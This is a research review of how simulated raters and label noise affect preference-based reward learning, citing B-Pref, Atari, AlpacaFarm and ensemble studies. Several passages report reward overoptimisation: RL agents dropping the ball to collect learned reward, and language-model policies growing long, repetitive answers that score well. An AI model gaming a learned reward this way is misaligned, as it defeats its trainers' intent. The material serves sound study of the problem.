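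These conversions assume that every pair is equally difficult. Suppose instead that half the pairs are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and the other half are so close that everybody guesses. Agreement is again 75%, but the average error rate is 25%. In general, if errors are independent and raters get no pair wrong more than half the time, 75% agreement means an average error rate between 15% and 25%.

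Agreement between raters doesn't reveal the errors they share. If everyone overlooks the same false claim, they agree and are all wrong. Suppose that 10% of pairs mislead every rater, and that each rater independently misjudges 15% of the rest. Any two raters then agree 77% of the time. From that agreement, the formula would give an error rate of 13%, but the true rate is 23.5%.

Raters can also disagree without either being wrong, and repeated judgments help to reveal this, as in the 60/40 example. Suppose people agree with their own earlier answers 85% of the time but with each other only 75% of the time. Self-agreement of 85% implies an error rate of about 8%. Two people who wanted the same things and made errors at that rate would also agree 85% of the time, so the 10-point gap comes from lasting differences between people. To produce it, their preferences would have to differ on about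 14% of pairs. A realistic simulation would then use several raters with different utility functions, each with an 8% error rate, instead of one rater with a 15% error rate.

Self-agreement can be low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses to questions they had asked in the past, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, which the formula converts to a 20% error rate. Agreement was 74% for pairs where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. A Boltzmann-noisy rater would show a difference in the same direction, but with so few comparisons this one could be due to chance. Switching to "about the same" also counted as a change, which makes people look less reliable than they would if forced to choose.

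Because of this result, the researchers tested their reward models only on pairs where raters had a strong preference. These pairs have cleaner labels, but a simulated rater calibrated on them would be too accurate for the full data set, where close comparisons are common.

### Slips, slope and shared bias

To see which kind of error people make, the experimenter plots disagreement against the utility gap. If the simulation will use a gold reward model, the gap can be the difference between its scores. Otherwise, the experimenter can estimate the gap by fitting a reward function to half of the labels, then measure disagreement in the other half. Using the same labels for both would make people look more consistent than they are, because fitting to a mistaken label shifts the estimated gap towards agreeing with it.

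Here is how often two raters of the same kind would disagree, if their errors are independent:

| Utility gap | Boltzmann errors, β = 1 | Boltzmann errors and 5% flips | 15% flips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% | 48% | 26% |
| 1 | 39% | 41% | 26% |
| 2 | 21% | 27% | 26% |
| 4 | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 10% | 26% |

The steepness of the fall in disagreement gives β. The level at which disagreement stops falling gives the rate of slips, which are errors people make however obvious the answer is. In the middle column, disagreement levels off at 9.5%, which is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, so the slip rate is 5%.

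Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater who judges some pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the others, which produces such a floor. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) considers the same model as well as one in which raters differ in β. Real data may need both, along with a term for bias:

P(A preferred to B) = e + (1 − 2e) × logistic(β × Δ + b),

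where Δ is the true utility gap, e is the slip rate and b is any push towards A that has nothing to do with its utility.

Leaving slips out of the model badly distorts the estimate of β. Suppose the rater in the middle column judges equal numbers of pairs with gaps of 1 and 8. Fitting β alone gives 0.41 instead of 1, because a high β makes even a few slips on the obvious pairs very unlikely. The fitted rater errs on 40% of the pairs with a gap of 1, while the real one errs on 29%. Perception researchers have long known about this problem. *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* (2017), a study of human vision, cites a 2001 warning about it and limits the lapse rate, the share of random answers, to between 0 and 6%.

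The slip rate is hard to measure. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) describes estimates of lapse rates as notoriously prone to bias. The main remedy is to include plenty of obvious pairs. If each rater slips 1% of the time, two raters will disagree on about 2% of these pairs, and they need to judge around 150 of them to have a 95% chance of disagreeing at least once.

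A floor can also appear when no rater has slipped, because the gold model may be confidently wrong about some pairs. Repeated labels help distinguish these cases too, because a rater who slipped will usually give a different answer the second time, while one who disagrees with the gold model will usually repeat the first answer.

A person's β and slip rate can both change with incentives. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) models attention as requiring effort, and shows that higher rewards for accuracy should reduce lapses and make answers more sensitive to small differences. In its estimates, the lapse rate at each end of the psychometric curve falls from about 21% at the lowest incentive to about 1% at the highest. Values measured with well-paid volunteers may therefore overstate the accuracy of hurried contractors.

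Estimating b requires a standard independent of the labels, such as the judgments of experts with time to check facts. Suppose raters pick the accurate response 88% of the time when both responses are equally long, but only 73% of the time when the inaccurate one is much longer. The extra length then reduces the log-odds of picking the accurate response by one unit, from 2 to 1.

Other checks require no experts. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100, and that of a reworded version at 0. These cases don't reveal the right scores, but they show that something other than a stable preference affected the answers. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of this inconsistency, so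 experimenters can't easily screen for it in advance.

### Setting the simulated rater and checking it

The fitted β applies only to the scores used to fit it. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) simulated raters with Boltzmann noise and adjusted β in small steps on 1,000 sample pairs until the raters reached a chosen error rate. To reach 20%, they needed a β of 1.1 for summaries but 1.9 for dialogues. An experimenter who copies a published β but uses different gold scores or pairs will get a different error rate.

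Simulated raters should match human raters in how often they err at each reward gap, how often they agree with each other, and how often they give the same answer when shown a pair again. Matching only the overall error rate isn't enough, because random flips are equally likely on every pair, while Boltzmann errors are more likely on pairs with similar rewards.

The final check uses human labels not used in the fitting, preferably from new people judging new pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* separates its training and test data by participant for this reason. The experimenter can compare the simulated rater's predicted probabilities with the human choices, then look for subsets where the predictions are poor, such as pairs with a large difference in length. A simulated rater that predicts well overall but badly on those pairs lacks a bias that people have.

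Errors in human labels limit accuracy in this test. If two people agree 75% of the time and make independent errors at the same rate on every pair, someone who knows every right answer would match one person's labels 85% of the time. A model could reach 85% partly by sharing people's biases, so reaching that figure isn't enough to pass.

### Published estimates of label noise

Experimenters who can't run such a study may turn to published noise rates, which differ enormously. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give these estimates for five common data sets:

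| Data set | Who supplied the labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The researchers made these estimates with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels when they conflict with a classifier's predictions, and nobody rechecked the labels. They also used labels on single responses instead of comparisons. Their HH-RLHF sample has 321,600 items, about twice the number of pairs in the data set, so they apparently split each comparison into a "good" response and a "bad" one. A rater who correctly picked the less terrible of two terrible responses would then seem to have called a terrible response good. The low estimates come from data sets with separate ratings for each response, where this problem doesn't arise.

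The two highest figures can't be rates of random error. If 48% of SHP's labels were random mistakes, any model would disagree with at least about 48% of new ones, but a survey table by Gao, Alon and Metzler lists a reward model that disagrees with only 26%. Similarly, if 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were random mistakes, no rater could disagree with fewer than 39% of them, but the same table lists AI raters that disagree with about 30%.

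That table gives noise rates for several tasks and kinds of rater. For MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the rates are 19% to 37% for people and 15% to 34% for AI raters. Rates for reward models range from about 21% on summaries to 37% on one of Meta's data sets. Many of these numbers are rates of disagreement with human labels, so they count human mistakes as model errors. If the human figures for MT-Bench are also rates of disagreement between two people, the formula would put each person's error rate at about 11% to 25%.

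Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the human labels in HH-RLHF with those of eight highly ranked reward models. None of the eight matched the human label on 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three matched it on another 18.7%. The often-repeated finding that over 25% of the data set is unreliable comes from adding these two figures.

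Yeh and colleagues then had three people re-examine 160 pairs and explain their choices, with the added options of answering that both responses were good or both were bad. Where all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label, 64% of the original labels were plain mistakes. Since that group is 7.1% of the data, its plain mistakes probably amount to less than 5% of the data set, although other groups may contain more. Where the annotators disagreed among themselves, plain mistakes accounted for only 2% of cases. Nearly all the rest came from subjective questions, different criteria, or different standards for how good a response had to be.

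A single data set can thus appear to have 39%, 30%, 26% or 5% bad labels, depending on what the labels are compared with. When they are compared with a learned reward model, the model's errors are counted as rater errors. If labels are wrong with probability e and the reward model is wrong with probability f, independently, they disagree with probability e(1 − f) + f(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 25% could mean that each is wrong about 15% of the time, or that the labels are perfect and the reward model is wrong 25% of the time. If both are biased towards longer responses, they make some of the same errors, and the estimate of label errors comes out too low. Using eight models helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and models trained on similar data may well make the same ones.

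These estimates are useful for finding labels worth rechecking, but they are a poor basis for setting a flip rate, and the 39% and 48% figures shouldn't be used for that at all.

### Bringing people closer to the model

Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the model better, instead of making the simulated rater more human. The simplest way is to give clearer instructions. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for images and text, three experts judged each example. Improving their instructions raised the rate of unanimous agreement on whether a response was correct, from 61% to 75%. If the experts erred independently and equally often, each expert's error rate fell from about 15% to 9%. But agreement would also rise if the new instructions led everyone to the same mistake.

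Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested displays, training and reworded questions in the delivery-van task. They randomly assigned people to groups and included a control group each time. All participants learned the true rewards first, so the researchers could calculate what each model predicted and compare it with people's answers. They then fitted rewards to subsets of the answers and counted how often the resulting policy was near-optimal.

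| Intervention | People per group | Aimed at total reward | Aimed at regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | Closer fit, better rewards | Closer fit, better rewards |
| Training, same task | 10 | Closer fit, worse rewards | Closer fit, better rewards |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | Closer fit, better rewards | No closer fit, better rewards |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly closer fit, better rewards | No significant change in fit, better rewards |

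The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by total reward, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage people to judge by regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so good decisions could turn out badly. One question was meant to make people consider how well each path turned out, including luck, but it moved their answers significantly towards regret instead. Wording can clearly change what people report, but experimenters have to measure the effect rather than assume that a question does what they intended.

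The evidence for using these methods elsewhere is still limited. Apart from the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, and all the tasks were small grid worlds. The researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a significance test. The participants also knew the exact rewards, which real raters never do.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that future studies could collect both comparisons judged by total reward and comparisons judged by regret. Judging by total reward shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judging by regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. A reward function fitted to both kinds of comparison would be more tightly constrained than one fitted to either alone.

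### What a paper should report

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, list three ways in which simulated labels differ from human ones, namely their errors, their form and their number. Their simulated rater gave the exact total reward of every stretch of behaviour, whereas people find comparisons easier and can label only a fraction of the data. They tested their method with added noise but left the other two differences for later work.

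For a reader to judge how far a result might carry over to people, a paper that uses simulated comparisons should give:

- The true utility function and, if it is a gold reward model, how often it agrees with human choices on the kind of pairs in the experiment.
- The full rule that turns utilities into labels, including β, slips, ties and any bias, and what information the simulated rater has about each outcome.
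- The spread of utility gaps in the data and the error rate that results, both overall and at different gaps.
- The number of labels per pair, and whether the program draws a new label each time, repeats the first one, or replaces the labels with a majority vote.
- The source of the noise level. If it comes from human data, the paper should say how many people judged how many pairs, what they were paid and asked, and how often they agreed with themselves and with each other. If it comes from a published agreement rate, the paper should show how it converted agreement into errors.
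- How well the simulated rater predicts human labels that played no part in setting it, or a plain statement that nobody has checked.
- Results for an oracle rater and for at least one rater with systematic errors, alongside those for the calibrated one.

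## Does the choice of simulated rater change which method wins in control tasks?

A simulated rater can be unrealistic and still be good enough for choosing between methods. If noisy labels lower every method's score by a tenth, a test with an oracle rater still identifies the best one. But if the ranking of the methods depends on the rater, the test may identify the wrong one.

### The B-Pref raters

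Lee and colleagues built B-Pref because earlier researchers had mostly tested their methods with an oracle. Their simulated rater is a short program that handles each pair of segments in four steps:

1. It adds up the true reward in each segment. If both totals are below a skip threshold, it declines to answer and the pair is dropped.
2. If the totals differ by less than a tie threshold, it calls the segments equally good.
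3. Otherwise it draws an answer from the Bradley-Terry formula with a chosen β. Here it multiplies the reward at step t of an H-step segment by γ^(H − t), so when γ is below 1, the end of the clip counts most.
4. It reverses the answer with probability ε.

Five of the six standard raters have one fault each:

| Rater | Setting | Behaviour it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0, no thresholds | None |
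| Stochastic | β = 1 | Inconsistency on close calls |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Slips |
| Skip | Skip threshold above zero | Declining when neither segment is any good |
| Equal | Tie threshold above zero | Calling near-equal segments a tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Remembering the end of a clip best |

In a 50-step segment, the myopic rater gives the last ten steps 65% of the weight and the first 25 steps 7%. It is the only one of the six raters that makes systematic errors, which occur on segments that start well and end badly, or the reverse. If both robots walk at a steady pace, it agrees with the oracle.

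Rewards have different scales in different tasks, so a fixed threshold would be strict in one task and lax in another. Lee and colleagues therefore set both thresholds to a tenth of what the current policy earns on average in a segment of that length. They left β at 1 in every task, although its effect also depends on the reward scale, so the stochastic rater may make many errors in a task with small reward gaps and almost none in one with large gaps.

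### What wrong labels did

In two of the benchmark's four tasks, a simulated body with two legs (Walker) or four (Quadruped) learns to walk. In the other two, a robot arm learns to press a button or sweep a puck into a hole. Lee and colleagues compared PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method, with PEBBLE, which stores the agent's past experience and rescores all of it whenever the learned reward changes. With both methods, the agent first explored without any reward so that the first clips would show varied behaviour. The score for the walking tasks was the agent's return divided by the return of an agent trained on the true reward, and the score for the arm tasks was the success rate.

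PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most of the environments, with the largest margins on the arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal raters, and often did badly with the mistake and stochastic raters. Wrong labels therefore lowered scores considerably but did little to change which method won, though a ranking of only two methods has few ways to change.

Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing to counter the mistake rater's errors, but it barely helped. This is unsurprising, since smoothing makes the model less confident without identifying which labels are wrong.

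Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed *RIME* specifically for the mistake rater, which they considered the most harmful of B-Pref's imperfect raters. They reasoned that a solution to the hard case should adapt to easier ones. Their filter uses the difference in loss between correct and reversed labels. If the loss on every correct label is at most ρ, the loss on a reversed label is at least about −ln ρ + ρ/2. With ρ = 0.1, this lower bound is 2.35, so the reversed labels are easy to spot.

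Filtering labels by a loss threshold works when correct labels are predictable, as an oracle's are. A Boltzmann-noisy rater answers close calls almost at random, so the best possible loss on such a pair is about 0.69 whichever way the rater answers, and no threshold can separate correct labels from wrong ones. A filter that handles flipped labels well may therefore help little with a Boltzmann-noisy rater. In the experiments with feature-dependent noise, where errors depended on the pair, the filter was often not the best method.

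### Why a tie can be worth more than a choice

On Quadruped, which Lee and colleagues describe as a hard environment, the skip and equal raters were more useful than the oracle. They did not test why, but the Bradley-Terry fit may explain it. When the rater calls a tie, the loss is lowest when the gap in learned reward is zero and rises as the gap grows in either direction, so a tie limits the size of the gap in a way that an oracle's choice never does.

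Suppose a rater compares outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10, and calls a tie whenever the gap is below 2. It ties the lower two and ranks the best above both. With the earlier penalty on large rewards, the learned rewards are −a, −a and 2a for some positive a. An agent trained on them will give up the middle outcome for any chance of the best one, even if it otherwise gets the worst. It should do so only if the chance is above 10%, but its error is smaller than that of an agent trained on the oracle's labels, which would require a chance above 50%. If the outcomes were worth 0, 9 and 10 instead, the rater would tie the upper two, and the agent would keep the 9 rather than gamble.

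Skipping probably helps for a different reason. The rule drops pairs in which both segments earn far less than the current policy usually does, such as two clips of the robot lying on its back. An oracle would still prefer one of the clips, and the network would be trained to score them differently. Without those pairs, more of the labels concern behaviour that at least resembles walking.

A tie from a person is less reliable than one from the equal rater, which calls a tie only when the two totals are close. A person may call a tie because they missed a difference that matters.

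### Contractors and an oracle in nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, made an early attempt to separate human mistakes from human disagreement with the game score. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. An oracle with access to the game score supplied most of the labels, and in one set-up contractors also supplied labels.

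Human labels gave better results than the oracle's in one game, Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The results differed little in most of the other games. The contractors who labeled the pairs made mistakes on 5% to 10% of them. When Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes to the oracle's labels at similar rates, performance dropped little in most games but substantially in Montezuma's Revenge.

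Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, so most pairs of clips are ties that contain no information about how to score. If only 200 of 6,800 pairs contained a point, a 10% error rate would reverse 20 of them, and there might be few correct labels about the same event to offset each wrong one.

Mistakes were only part of the problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score doesn't penalize, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more learned reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. No amount of flip noise would have produced these behaviours. A test with the mistake rater would have correctly warned of the problem in Montezuma's Revenge but captured only half of the reasons for it, and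 it would have given little warning about Pong.

Enduro shows that an oracle's excessive precision can also be harmless. Points accumulate continuously in this racing game, so the oracle picked a winner even between clips that differed by a single point. The reward model failed to predict many of these choices, and its loss stayed at more than four times the lowest possible value. But it learned about crashes and other large events, and the agent played well.

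Ibarz and colleagues compared several methods using the oracle, but tested only one of them with human labels. Each human result came from a single run. The experiment therefore shows that the rater affects the score, but not whether the methods would have ranked differently with human labels.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Many methods try to save labels by asking only about the most informative pairs, usually by training several reward models and picking pairs on which they disagree. Ibarz and colleagues found this no better than choosing at random, but Lee and colleagues found it clearly better on Quadruped. There, the equal rater called more ties on pairs selected this way than on random ones, yet the agents earned more reward, which is another sign that ties aren't wasted labels.

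*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares five ways of tracking uncertainty about the reward, including its own method, PreferenceEKF. The data were recordings from 12 tasks, such as running, navigating a maze and twirling a pen. Each method started with eight labels and then received 60 more, for pairs chosen from a pool of 150,000 either at random or by how much the label was expected to reduce the method's uncertainty. The score measured how well the reward model predicted the rater's labels on new pairs.

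In the main tests, the labels came from a Boltzmann-noisy rater with β = 7, which mislabeled about 5% to 15% of pairs. Choosing which pairs to label, rather than picking them at random, gave a significant advantage for three of the five methods. The ensemble of separately trained networks gained the most. PreferenceEKF gained only slightly (p = 0.077), and a method based on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, did not gain at all. With two simpler rules for choosing pairs, PreferenceEKF did no better than with random pairs, even on simulated labels.

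Zhou and Biyik then repeated the comparison with crowdsourced human labels. None of the five methods did better with chosen pairs than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. They suspect that the labels mixed the preferences of many people, which a method designed for a single rater can't represent.

That is plausible, but a wrong noise model could have the same effect. The selection rule assumes a certain level of noise when it estimates how much an answer will reveal. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and they predict opposite answers to a question with 90% confidence. The rule's estimate is then 0.53 bits. If people would give the predicted answer only 70% of the time under either reward function, the answer is worth just 0.12 bits. Choosing pairs by this rule then helps little, and it can do harm if the pairs that look most informative are the ones people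 find most confusing. The human test also used five runs per task instead of 12, so a small advantage would have been harder to detect.

The simulated rater in this study made errors at a rate close to the one Ibarz and colleagues observed in their contractors, yet the advantage seen with simulated labels did not appear with human labels.

The differences between methods also mattered less for behaviour than for prediction. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all five methods led to similar returns, at or slightly below those from the true reward.

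### Human labels that contradict the task

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn only from recordings. Its method, FB-PbRL, first learns from unlabelled recordings which situations each action tends to lead to, then uses comparisons to infer which of those situations the rater wants. The simulated rater called close pairs ties in most of the 16 tasks, and FB-PbRL had the highest score in 15 of them. On Quadruped, it stayed ahead of its competitors even with 20% of the labels flipped.

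They tested human labels on three other tasks, against the two competing methods that could use a fixed set of labels. The simulated rows are averages over four tasks:

| Labels | Task | DPPO | LiRE | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Cheetah | 202 | 313 | 622 |
| Simulated | Walker | 242 | 233 | 763 |
| Simulated | Quadruped | 309 | 379 | 847 |
| Simulated | PointMass | 16 | 102 | 571 |
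| Human | Pen-human | 76 | 5 | 70 |
| Human | Pen-cloned | 75 | 14 | 89 |
| Human | Button press | 50 | 70 | 71 |

LiRE beat DPPO in three of the four groups of tasks with simulated labels, but did far worse than DPPO on both pen tasks. The rater may not explain this difference, because the tasks and recordings also differ, and Yang and colleagues attribute LiRE's poor pen results to its need for segments that appear in several comparisons. DPPO's narrow lead on Pen-human is well within the variation between runs.

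In the pen tasks from the Adroit group, a simulated hand twirls a pen. Yang and colleagues compared the human labels for these tasks with the task's reward and found that 60% of the labels contradicted it on Pen-human and 55% on Pen-cloned. They call this noise and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method in these tasks.

Independent slips are a poor explanation for raters contradicting the reward on more than 50% of pairs, since even a rater who tossed a coin every time would contradict it on about half. With 100 labels, a coin-tosser would reach 60% about 3% of the time and 55% about 18% of the time, so chance can't be ruled out in a small data set. With 1,000 labels, both figures would be very unlikely by chance, so something systematic would have to be pushing people away from the reward.

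People's preferences may have differed from the reward. They may have judged where the pen ended up, as Knox and colleagues found with the delivery van, while the reward adds up every moment of the clip. They may have preferred smooth movements, or been unable to see what the reward measures. Some labels may also have been recorded the wrong way round.

The agents' scores also give reason to doubt that these labels are just a very noisy version of the reward. When Yang and colleagues flipped close to half of the labels on Quadruped, every method they tested got much worse. On the pen tasks, where even more of the labels contradicted the reward, FB-PbRL and DPPO still scored between 70 and 89. Either the labels contained useful information that the reward doesn't measure, or they had little effect on the scores.

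The second possibility is a real concern. The pen recordings come from D4RL, which Yang and colleagues avoided in their main tests because agents trained on it can do well even when the reward is wrong, a problem known as "survival instinct". For the pen tasks they also added a component that imitates the recorded behaviour. Training again in separate runs, one with random labels and one with every label reversed, would show how much the labels contributed. Asking the same people about the same pairs again would help distinguish preferences from guesses.

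### Which rankings held

The most direct comparison of raters is in *To Go Far, Go Together*, which used the same methods and tasks with oracle labels and with B-Pref noise. Its 12 simulated users each wanted a robot to run in a particular style, such as at a certain speed or with a certain use of energy. The proposed method, CurriPO, trains a policy for one user and then uses it as a starting point for users who are harder to satisfy. These are average satisfaction scores over the four tasks:

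| Method | Oracle labels | B-Pref noise |
|---|---|---|
| CurriPO | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Learned reward plus an exploration bonus | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Learned reward alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| IPL (no separate reward model) | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| VPL (one model of all users' preferences) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| CPL (no reward model) | 0.14 | 0.14 |

CurriPO came first in all four tasks with both kinds of label. The second and third methods swapped places on average, and the runner-up changed in two tasks. In one of them, where users cared about both speed and energy, the exploration bonus went from helping (0.24 against 0.22 without it) to hurting (0.17 against 0.22). With only three runs per result, most of the other changes are too small to interpret.

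The clear winners in these studies mostly stayed ahead when the rater changed. PEBBLE makes better use of past experience, CurriPO finds better starting points, and FB-PbRL learns a great deal before it sees any labels. Much of their advantage comes from these strengths rather than from how they handle labels, and worse labels hurt competing methods too. The results call for caution, partly because the researchers who developed each winning method also ran the test.

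The results that changed were for methods that try to get more out of each label, either by choosing which pairs to compare or by filtering out mistakes. These methods depend on assumptions about how the rater errs, so tests of them are the most vulnerable to an unrealistic rater. Of these studies, only Zhou and Biyik's compared several methods on the same tasks with both simulated and human labels, and in that study the advantage of choosing pairs disappeared.

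## How label errors change overoptimisation in language models

With language models, the simulated rater affects how far experimenters can optimise a policy against the learned reward before true utility starts to fall. Perfect labels don't prevent the fall, but they can delay it until after an experiment ends. The experimenter may then greatly overestimate how much optimisation a method can safely take.

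### Overoptimisation with perfect labels

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation using a gold reward model with six billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. When they optimised a language model against the learned rewards, true utility rose and then fell, even though no label was wrong.

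If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true utility closely followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes how much optimisation helps at first, and b describes how quickly it stops helping. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which delays the fall in gain.

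More labels also increased true utility and reduced overoptimisation, though the effect didn't follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised true utility substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it.

Random error in the learned reward is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward equals true utility plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues prove that a response whose learned reward is x above average then has an expected true utility of

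x × V(utility) / (V(utility) + V(noise))

above average, where V is the variance. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Half of a larger gain is still a larger gain, so true utility keeps rising.

They think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Mistaken labels could make this worse by giving the model weaker evidence about which features matter, and would then do more harm than noise added to each score.

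### A rater that was too consistent

*AlpacaFarm* used prompted language models as raters instead of a gold reward model. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people 65% of the time and people agreed with each other 66% of the time, so by that measure the prompt was an excellent substitute for a human rater.

The researchers then trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons and increased the amount of optimisation. With human labels, the win rate against a fixed reference model rose and then fell. With GPT-4's labels, it did not fall, and best-of-1024 sampling looked much better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With human labels and human judges, PPO won 55% of its comparisons with the reference model. Best-of-16 and best-of-1024 each won 51%, so the additional samples did not improve the win rate.

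To make the simulation less consistent, the researchers built a pool of 13 raters from three language models, using different prompts and random sampling. They also flipped 25% of the training labels. They measured each source's variance as the rate at which one answer differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of labels | Variance | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
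| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| Pool of 13 | 0.26 | No |
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| Pool of 13 with 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes |

When the researchers tested the pool and the label flips separately with best-of-n sampling, the flips mattered most. Without them, win rates kept rising for both the pool and the single GPT-4 prompt. Adding flips to the single prompt seemed to be enough to produce overoptimisation, although the effect was strongest with the pool and the flips together.

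The simulation needed more label noise to produce overoptimisation than people's inconsistency would suggest. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, the pool's variance of 0.26 means that each answer matches the pool's usual answer about 80% of the time. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers the match rate to 65%, which gives the measured variance of 0.43. The human variance of 0.35 corresponds to a match rate of 73%, and flipping about 12% of the pool's labels would reproduce it. But overoptimisation did not appear even in a test with 17.5% of labels flipped.

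One possible reason is that people's preferences are harder for a reward model to learn than another language model's, and the extra flips made up for the difference.

### A realistic simulator can train a worse model

The noisy pool ranked methods well. Across all the models tested, the rank correlation between simulated and human results was 0.98. It was still 0.94 without the outside systems, which were easy to rank because they differed widely in quality. PPO came first among the methods tested both ways, followed by best-of-1024 and expert iteration, which trains a model on its own best-of-n responses.

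The rankings of methods carried over from simulated to human labels better than the best settings did. The researchers settled on a KL penalty of 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. They note that the right value depends on the scale of the learned reward. Label flips shrink reward gaps, so they may explain part of the difference. An experimenter can therefore use such a simulator to choose a method but may still need human labels to tune it.

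The noisy pool was also a poor source of labels for a model that people would use. These are the win rates when people judged the responses:

| Model | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO trained on the noisy pool | 43% |
| PPO trained on the single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| PPO trained on human labels | 55% |

Training a model on the noisy pool reproduced the damage that inconsistent labels do. Consistent labels from GPT-4 led to a better model but a misleading test. Similar results have standard errors of just under two points, so the seven-point difference is probably real, but the one-point drop from the starting model could easily be chance.

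These experiments also do not measure any bias that the training labels share with the final judge. People preferred the longer response 62% of the time, and the simulated pool did so 64% of the time. After 40 steps of PPO on human labels, the average response had grown from 278 to 683 characters. If people overvalue length, this growth would raise the measured win rate even where it made the responses worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own set-up, which measures how far the learned reward differs from the gold model's labels but not how far those labels differ from what people want.

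### Averaging several reward models

Coste and colleagues tested whether an ensemble of reward models could prevent overoptimisation. They rebuilt the 2022 set-up with open models, using a seven-billion-parameter gold model and up to 46,000 comparisons. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same labels with different random seeds. They ran their main tests with perfect labels and again with 25% of the labels flipped.

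They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which lowered the reward when the models disagreed. Suppose four models correctly give a response 0 and the fifth gives it 10. The mean is 2, which is still too high. The lowest score is 0. The variance is 16, so the mean minus half the variance is −6.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, an ensemble of reward models achieved a final true utility up to about 30% higher than a single reward model when the labels were perfect, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were flipped. Averaging the ensemble's rewards led to overoptimisation only with flipped labels. The other two ways of combining the rewards did not lead to overoptimisation in either case.

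Label errors therefore changed which method looked adequate. An experimenter who used only perfect labels would have found little reason to prefer the more cautious combinations to a simple mean.

The increase from 30% to 75% is harder to interpret, because flips also lower the single reward model's result, which is the baseline for the percentage. If a single model's gain fell from 1 to 0.5 and the ensemble's from 1.3 to 0.875, the improvement would rise from 30% to 75%, but the absolute advantage would rise only from 0.3 to 0.375. The ensemble with the variance penalty won 57.2% of head-to-head comparisons against single reward models with perfect labels and 58.2% with noisy ones. Win rates ignore the size of each win, but they suggest a much smaller change in the ensemble's advantage.

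Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious combinations reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it required a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its final performance. Without enough restraint, policies trained on single reward models produced long, repetitive answers. One policy, when asked for the airport nearest Seattle, gave the right airport and then kept repeating that it was a major hub.

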